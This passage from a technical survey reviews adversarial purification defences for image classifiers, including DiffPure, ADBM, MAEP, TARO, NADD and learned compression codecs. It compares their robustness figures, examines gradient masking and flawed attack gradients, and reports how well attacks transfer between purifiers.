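The training uses no adversarial examples. The classifier learns only to handle the purifier's side effects, just as Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers to handle denoised images.

The distance the purifier may move an image controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 under a 20-step BPDA attack and under an attack computed on the classifier alone.

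| Purification limit ($\ell_2$) | Clean | Attack on classifier alone | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

The defence kept 67.9% accuracy on $\ell_\infty$ changes, 66.9% on $\ell_1$ and 63.9% on $\ell_2$ when BPDA attacked 1,000 test images for 200 steps with a limit of 3. The similar scores are encouraging for unseen attacks, since the defence trained on none of these three types of change.

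Hoang and colleagues' conclusion that PurSAMERE outperforms ADBM and DiffPure rests on an invalid comparison. They label ADBM's score of 47.7% and DiffPure's 42.2% as BPDA results, but the ADBM team obtained both with exact gradients. Under BPDA, DiffPure had scored 81.40%, which is higher than PurSAMERE's 67.9%. Nobody has published PurSAMERE's accuracy under exact gradients.

They used BPDA because the purifier involves projections and a long optimisation, but neither rules out a better attack. Projections have usable derivatives almost everywhere, and an attacker could differentiate through a shortened search with fewer noise levels, as Lee and Kim did with DiffPure. Removing the randomness still helps, because an attacker can't weaken the defence by resubmitting an image and a tester doesn't have to average over noise.

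### Purifiers trained without a diffusion model

Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, trained a masked autoencoder to turn attacked images directly into clean ones. Their purifier, MAEP, sees an attacked image $x_a$ with half its patches hidden by a mask $M$, and minimises

$$L = \big\|x - P(M \odot x_a)\big\|_1$$

The purifier learns from the visible patches to remove the attack, and from the hidden ones to use the surrounding picture. At test time it receives the whole image. Its purification loss compares pixels, like that of Liao and colleagues' first denoiser, and includes no classification loss.

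On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, MAEP reached 92.30% clean and 88.73% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Chen and Lu state that the attacks were non-adaptive, meaning they targeted the classifier without the purifier. In the same test, DiffPure scored 87.29% and DISCO, which trains on the same kind of purification loss as MAEP, scored 85.33%. However, Lee and Kim had reduced DISCO's accuracy to zero with gradients through the purifier. MAEP's 88.73% therefore does not measure its white-box robustness.

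On CIFAR-100, MAEP was more accurate on attacked images (76.22%) than on clean ones (73.67%). Chen and Lu suggest that it mainly learned to map attacked images to clean ones. It may apply a similar correction to images that are already clean.

Chen and Lu's results on clean images are more useful because they don't depend on the strength of an attack. Diffusion purifiers make a picture more like their training data, while classifiers usually learn from images with altered colours and shapes. When Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell about twice as much with three diffusion purifiers as with MAEP. With MAEP trained only on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 77.84%, compared with 70.01% for DiffPure with an ImageNet diffusion model and 80.85% without a purifier. A purifier that changes less of the picture preserves more of the information the classifier uses, but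 it may also leave more of the attack.

### Which results can be compared

The table gives CIFAR-10 results at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. "Exact PGD" means 200 steps with exact gradients and 20 random samples per step.

| Defence | Part trained | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | classifier | 93.25% | 70.72% | AutoAttack |
| DiffPure | none | 92.5% | 42.2% | exact PGD |
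| ADBM | diffusion model | 91.9% | 47.7% | exact PGD |
| Deterministic diffusion purifier | none | 88.38% | 4.98% | noise known |
| the same with ADDT | diffusion model | 88.77% | 39.16% | noise known |
| DiffPure with ADDT | diffusion model | 89.94% | 55.76% | PGD, settings uncertain |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | none | 92.03% | 50.57% | PGD, gradient through sign steps unclear |
| RAMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | purifier | 93.11% | 62.13% | PGD, gradient through sign steps unclear |
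| PurSAMERE | classifier | 84.6% | 67.9% | BPDA, 200 steps |
| MAEP | purifier | 92.30% | 88.73% | AutoAttack on the classifier alone |

The rows for DiffPure and ADBM are directly comparable, since they share a classifier, an attack and a reverse process. Both can be roughly compared with adversarial training, because each defence faced an attack suited to it. The two rows with known noise can also be compared with each other, but that test is much harsher than the rest.

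The figure for DiffPure with ADDT comes from *AMRM-Pure*, which took several of its other comparison rows from the ADBM paper, so the figure may come from a different attack than the one used on AMRM-Pure. The AMRM-Pure and RAMRM-Pure rows are comparable only with each other. PurSAMERE and MAEP have no comparable row, and DiffPure's scores of 81.40% under BPDA and 87.29% under the classifier-only attack show how much both tests can overstate robustness.

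## 2025-2026: new purifiers, shared weaknesses and tests beyond small images

Some researchers responded to the re-tests of DiffPure with new purifiers, while others investigated where purification's remaining robustness comes from. One new purifier, TARO, is designed to counter the low-frequency attack of Kassis and colleagues, which had reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3%.

### TARO and the low-frequency attack

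DiffPure adds noise to an image once and then removes it. TARO instead adjusts the image over about 20 small steps. At each step it makes two noisy copies of the current image, one with little noise and one with more, and a pre-trained diffusion model denoises both. The lightly noised copy keeps more detail but also more of the attack. If $u_f$ is this fine estimate and $u_c$ is the coarse one, TARO moves the image towards

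$$u_\gamma = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) set $\gamma$ to 1.4 for this two-copy version, so the target overshoots the fine estimate. If the coarse estimate of a pixel is 0.50 and the fine one is 0.60, the target is 0.64. Overshooting restores detail that the classifier needs, but it also amplifies any part of the attack that only the fine estimate retains. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 73.6% with $\gamma = 0.5$, 87.0% with 1.5 and 55.8% with 3.

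This basic version, TARO-2, needs no training on attacks. A variant, TARO-2-AA, adds a network trained on adversarial perturbations, which steers the purifier so that whatever it removes looks like an attack. The network comes from AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the same two researchers. The low-frequency results cover only the variant:

| Defence | Attack on the defence itself | Images made against DiffPure |
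|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 0.0% | – |
| DiffPure | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| TARO-2-AA | 90.1% | 94.7% |

The attack ran for 100 steps and averaged gradients over 20 purifications at each step. It was so slow that Wesego and Rooshenas used only 64 CIFAR-10 images, in three trials. The 90.1% matches 173 correct answers out of 192. Its margin of error is about four points if each trial used different images and about seven if all three used the same ones. TARO-2-AA's lead over AAOpt is small enough that it could be chance, but its lead over DiffPure is too large for that.

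The images that break DiffPure don't break TARO-2-AA. An attack designed for TARO-2-AA might still break it, depending on the gradients, but the paper doesn't specify whether the low-frequency attack computed gradients through every purification step. The paper's main PGD tests used a one-step approximation, which takes less compute.

### Gradients through a purifier that optimises

Wesego and Rooshenas re-tested CLIPure, which also optimises each image before classification. The reported accuracies of its two versions under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were 91.1% and 88.0%. With corrected gradients, both fell to 0.0%.

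The error is easy to make. Suppose a purifier changes an image $z$ by gradient descent on some loss $L$:

$$z' = z - \eta\,\nabla L(z), \qquad \frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = I - \eta\,\nabla^2 L(z)$$

An attacker needs the whole derivative on the right, including the second derivatives of $L$. By default, PyTorch treats $\nabla L(z)$ as a constant when the attacker differentiates through the step. This leaves only the identity $I$, so an attack that looks exact is really BPDA with the identity. Averaging over more random runs can't restore the missing second-derivative term.

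TARO carries a similar risk because it treats its target as fixed during each update. If the attack does the same, its gradient contains no information about the diffusion model. Wesego and Rooshenas tested a version that doesn't treat the target as fixed, and TARO-2's accuracy under PGD fell only from 88.3% to 86.5%. But this version changes the purifier as well as the attack. A cleaner test would keep the purifier unchanged and let only the attacker differentiate through the target.

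They did run AutoAttack through the full optimisation, on 128 images. The table compares it with their other CIFAR-10 tests.

| Attack | TARO-2 | TARO-2-AA |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, 8/255 | 88.9% | 92.5% |
| PGD, 8/255, one-step gradient | 88.3% | 86.9% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255, full gradient | 71.1% | 87.5% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ 0.5, one-step gradient | 69.2% | 88.2% |

The full-gradient attack lowered TARO-2's PGD result by 17 points, about twice the margin of error for 128 images. The $\ell_2$ row also suggests that the one-step attack was too weak at 8/255. Most defences keep more accuracy at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 than at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, as DiffPure does in the same paper (82.1% against 51.3%), but TARO-2 keeps less. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that $\ell_2$ changes are smoother and more spread out, but an $\ell_\infty$ attack typically changes almost every pixel value, so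 its changes are at least as spread out.

Adding a further term that penalises disagreement between the two denoised copies raised TARO-2's $\ell_2$ accuracy to 89.0%, but the full-gradient test didn't include this version. The PGD tests also combined 20 purifications of each attacked image, which makes them easier for the defender than the single-purification tests of DiffPure.

TARO-2-AA's 87.5% robust accuracy is the most striking result here, only 3.5 points below clean accuracy in the same test and about 14 points above the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. CLIPure's original scores looked just as good, so TARO-2-AA should be tested with an independent attack that uses carefully checked gradients before anyone relies on the figure.

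### NADD: more noise inside a ring

DiffPure can't add much noise without losing the class of the picture. *NADD* presents a purifier that uses more noise in both directions and corrects the image as it removes the noise. Pulling the image back towards the input helps preserve its class, but the input may be an adversarial example, so pulling it too close would restore the attack. The correction therefore aims for a ring around the input $x$:

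$$\kappa_{\min} \le d(\hat{x}, x) \le \kappa_{\max}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the purified image and $d$ measures distance. The inner limit keeps the purified image away from the attacked one, and the outer limit stops it drifting towards an unrelated picture. But because the ring constrains only distance, it can contain images of both the right and wrong classes, and the diffusion model still has to find one of the right class.

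NADD kept 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, two percentage points more than the best earlier diffusion purifier in the paper's comparison. It also purified images faster, taking 1.08 seconds per image on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 47 seconds for a purifier by Lee and Kim that runs the diffusion process eight times.

The paper calls 44.23% a record for adversarial training as well, but Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier reached 56.4% at the same limit in the same year. The paper also says that NADD doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients, yet conjectures that extra noise matters for "deceiving white-box attacks". These claims are hard to reconcile, because a better attack could succeed against noise that only misleads the current one. The AutoAttack result doesn't settle whether NADD relies on obfuscated gradients,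 since AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers.

### Realistic compression: robust, or just hard to attack?

Image compression can also serve as purification. A codec such as JPEG discards detail to save space, which may also remove some of the attack. Newer codecs use neural networks to reconstruct the picture, and some generate plausible texture where detail is missing. *Keep It Real* tests whether this realism helps against attacks by placing CRDR, a codec with an adjustable level of realism, in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images under a PGD attack that computes gradients through the codec.

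| Realism | Limit | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 4/255 | 46.1% | 16.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| high | 4/255 | 62.0% | 36.1% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| low | 8/255 | 46.1% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| high | 8/255 | 62.0% | 24.4% | 8.9% | 6.5% |

Realism raises clean accuracy by 16 points, so clearer pictures explain some of the gain under attack, but not all of it. At 4/255, the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy under the longest attack, while the low-realism version kept 17%. The table also shows that increasing the attack from ten to 400 steps cut the high-realism score at 4/255 almost in half, so ten-step results can be misleading.

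*Keep It Real* attributes the advantage to real robustness rather than gradient masking. It suggests that realistic reconstructions have "inherent robustness" because they stay within the range of images the classifier was trained on. One piece of evidence against masking is that the loss around an attacked image is about equally jagged at both levels of realism. If both versions mask gradients to the same degree, masking can't easily explain the difference between them.

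But gradient masking can still inflate both scores, and CRDR has some, according to the paper's appendix. When the defence compressed each image several times in a row, the attack worked better with gradients from fewer rounds than the defence used. At 16/255, gradients from a network trained to imitate the codec also lowered accuracy more than the true gradients did, to 8.0% instead of 13.9%. The evidence suggests that the defence has a modest amount of real robustness at 4/255, but that some of its measured accuracy comes from the difficulty of attacking the codec.

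The apparent robustness of Hyperprior, another codec in the study, came almost entirely from gradient masking. It kept 78.8% accuracy at 4/255 under ten-step PGD with its own gradients, and replacing those gradients with random noise made hardly any difference in longer attacks. When the attacker used gradients from the imitating network, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

Like the purifiers that Croce and colleagues tested, the codec didn't help classifiers that were already robust. Putting CRDR in front of 11 leading ImageNet models from RobustBench lowered each model's accuracy at 4/255 by four to six points.

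*Keep It Real* leaves out diffusion-based codecs, which produce the most realistic pictures, because attacking them takes too much computation. In a small test on a diffusion purifier, attacking 64 images at 8/255 took two A100 processors two days. The purifier used only nine diffusion steps so that the attack could follow its gradients, but its accuracy under attack was still about 20% after adjusting for clean accuracy.

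### How purification shrinks an attack

CRDR gives the same output every time, so randomness can't explain its robustness. Diffusion purifiers, however, add random noise. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) separated the effect of this noise from that of the rest of the purification.

Liu and Wei found that purification moves an attacked image further from the original. On CIFAR-10, it increased the average $\ell_2$ distance from the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of that distance comes from the purifier's random draws, which affected the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did.

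They then held the noise fixed and gave it to the attacker, as the ADDT team also did. Under PGD at 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% with unknown noise to 23.7% with known noise. Under BPDA at 4/255, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

Liu and Wei count only the accuracy under known noise as real robustness and call the rest gradient masking. They point out that EOT finds a change that works on average over many noise draws, which may differ from the best change for the draw the defence will use. The correlation between the two changes was only 0.17. But as in the ADDT team's test, the extra accuracy under unknown noise is real protection against an attacker who can't predict the noise and has only one attempt. The gap between accuracy under known and unknown noise also depends on the attack. With EOT, accuracy under unknown noise was 59.3%, and the ADBM team's longer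 attack had reduced a similar purifier's accuracy further.

What remains under known noise comes from contraction. When the noise is the same, two nearby inputs end up closer together than they started. Liu and Wei measure this as

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|f(x+\eta) - f(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

where $f$ is the purifier with its noise fixed and $\eta$ is a small change to the image $x$. A ratio of 0.25 means that a quarter of the change survives. (They call this compression, but it has nothing to do with file size.) The table shows the ratio for random changes and the accuracy under PGD with known noise on CIFAR-10.

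| Noising steps | Random reverse process: ratio | Accuracy | Deterministic reverse process: ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% | 0.64 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% | 0.36 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% | 0.28 | 10.9% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% | 0.24 | 15.6% |

DiffPure's usual 100 steps shrink an 8/255 change to roughly 1.8/255 before it reaches the classifier. An ordinary classifier resists some changes of that size. Liu and Wei used this ratio and the classifier's own sensitivity to predict 26.0% accuracy for the random version and 10.6% for the deterministic one, close to the measured values. For a third version, they predicted 40.9%, but the measured accuracy was 34.9%. An attacker can look for directions in which the purifier shrinks changes less than average.

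According to their analysis, a diffusion model mainly shrinks changes that make a picture look unnatural and preserves changes that turn one natural-looking picture into another. This fits the success of the low-frequency attack. The table also gives some support to *NADD*'s strategy, since more noise led to stronger contraction and higher accuracy even when the attacker knew every random draw.

### One set of images against eight purifiers

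An attacker may not need access to the purifier. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed adversarial images against one purifier and submitted them unchanged to eight others. On average, 80.4% of these attacks succeeded at 4/255.

The eight targets were an averaging filter, a Gaussian filter with added noise, JPEG and five diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure and MimicDiffusion. The attacker used a different diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps. The attack was ordinary PGD with 40 steps and five random samples at each step, so it needed about 600 forward passes through the diffusion network per image, compared with 400,000 for the ADBM paper's exact attack on DiffPure.

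Wang and colleagues set strict conditions so that they would count only attacks that really transfer:

- They set the main limit at 4/255 instead of the 16/255 common in transfer studies, because large changes can damage a picture enough to confuse almost any classifier.
- They ran separate tests in which the attacker had to produce a chosen wrong class.
- They tested transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network, to see whether a shared design was enough.
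- They used only images that every system under comparison had classified correctly before the attack, 500 in each test.

Their tests on ordinary classifiers show why the limit matters. They computed attacks on a ResNet-50 and tried them on three networks of other designs. The strongest transfer method succeeded 71.9% of the time at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255. When the attacker had to produce a chosen class at 4/255, it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Even between networks of the same design, PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in only 0.4% of cases.

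All the purifiers in the study protected the same ordinary ResNet-50, and the attacker had full access to it. Wang and colleagues fixed the classifier to isolate the effect of the purifier. They argue that sharing it doesn't guarantee transfer, since images made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong diffusion purifiers. This is reasonable evidence that the shared classifier doesn't explain everything, but it doesn't show that the attack would work without one. The 80.4% figure doesn't cover defenders with a private classifier, who might be much safer.

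Results for adversarially trained classifiers give some reason to expect less transfer. Four such networks with different designs shared no weights or final stage, and PGD images made on one fooled another in only 5.8% of cases on average at 4/255. Direct attacks on these networks succeeded between 14% and 42% of the time, so they are harder to attack to begin with and the comparison with purifiers is rough.

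The 80.4% also can't be converted to a robust accuracy and compared with the earlier figures for DiffPure. It covers only images that all the systems initially classified correctly, and it averages results from diffusion purifiers and from simple filters that have never been strong defences.

To explain why attacks transfer between purifiers, Wang and colleagues mapped where each purifier lets changes through. They added random noise to a picture several times and marked the places where the purified output still varied with the noise. Different purifiers left similar areas exposed, and the stronger ones mainly left fewer of them. A purifier with few exposed areas is therefore a good substitute for an attacker to use, because a change that survives it is likely to survive other purifiers too. Switching at random between several purifiers would add little protection if they all expose the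 same places.

TARO-2-AA may be an exception, since it kept 94.7% accuracy on images made against DiffPure with the same diffusion model. But those images came from the low-frequency attack, and Wang and colleagues didn't target TARO.

### Larger pictures, natural distortions and questions about images

Wesego and Rooshenas also tested TARO on ImageNette, one of AToP's test sets. TARO-2 lowered clean accuracy from 82.9% to 81.6% and kept 72.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. TARO-2-AA, which adds the network trained on attacks, kept 67.3%. That network had helped against several attacks on CIFAR-10, but it weakened the defence here.

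Another test uses images with everyday damage that isn't designed to fool the classifier. The next table gives accuracy with a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 images with five kinds of damage.

| Damage | No purifier | TARO-2 | TARO-2-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 45.6% | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| JPEG compression | 75.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Snow | 83.5% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Elastic distortion | 82.9% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
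| Brightness | 93.8% | 91.3% | 89.4% |

The benefit is large for noise and compression but almost disappears for elastic distortion, which bends the picture. TARO-2-AA does worse than no purifier on bent pictures, and both versions do worse than no purifier on pictures with altered brightness. Diffusion models learn to remove noise, and a bent or brightened picture may still resemble the natural images they learned from. Deliberate bending by an attacker could do more harm than these random distortions.

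Wang and colleagues extended their transfer tests to systems that answer questions about pictures. They changed only the picture, keeping the question and the language model fixed, and compared different image encoders. These are the networks that turn a picture into input for the language model. Images made against one adversarially trained encoder transferred to some extent to other adversarially trained encoders, but images made against an ordinary encoder transferred poorly to them. These systems had no purifier in front of the encoder.
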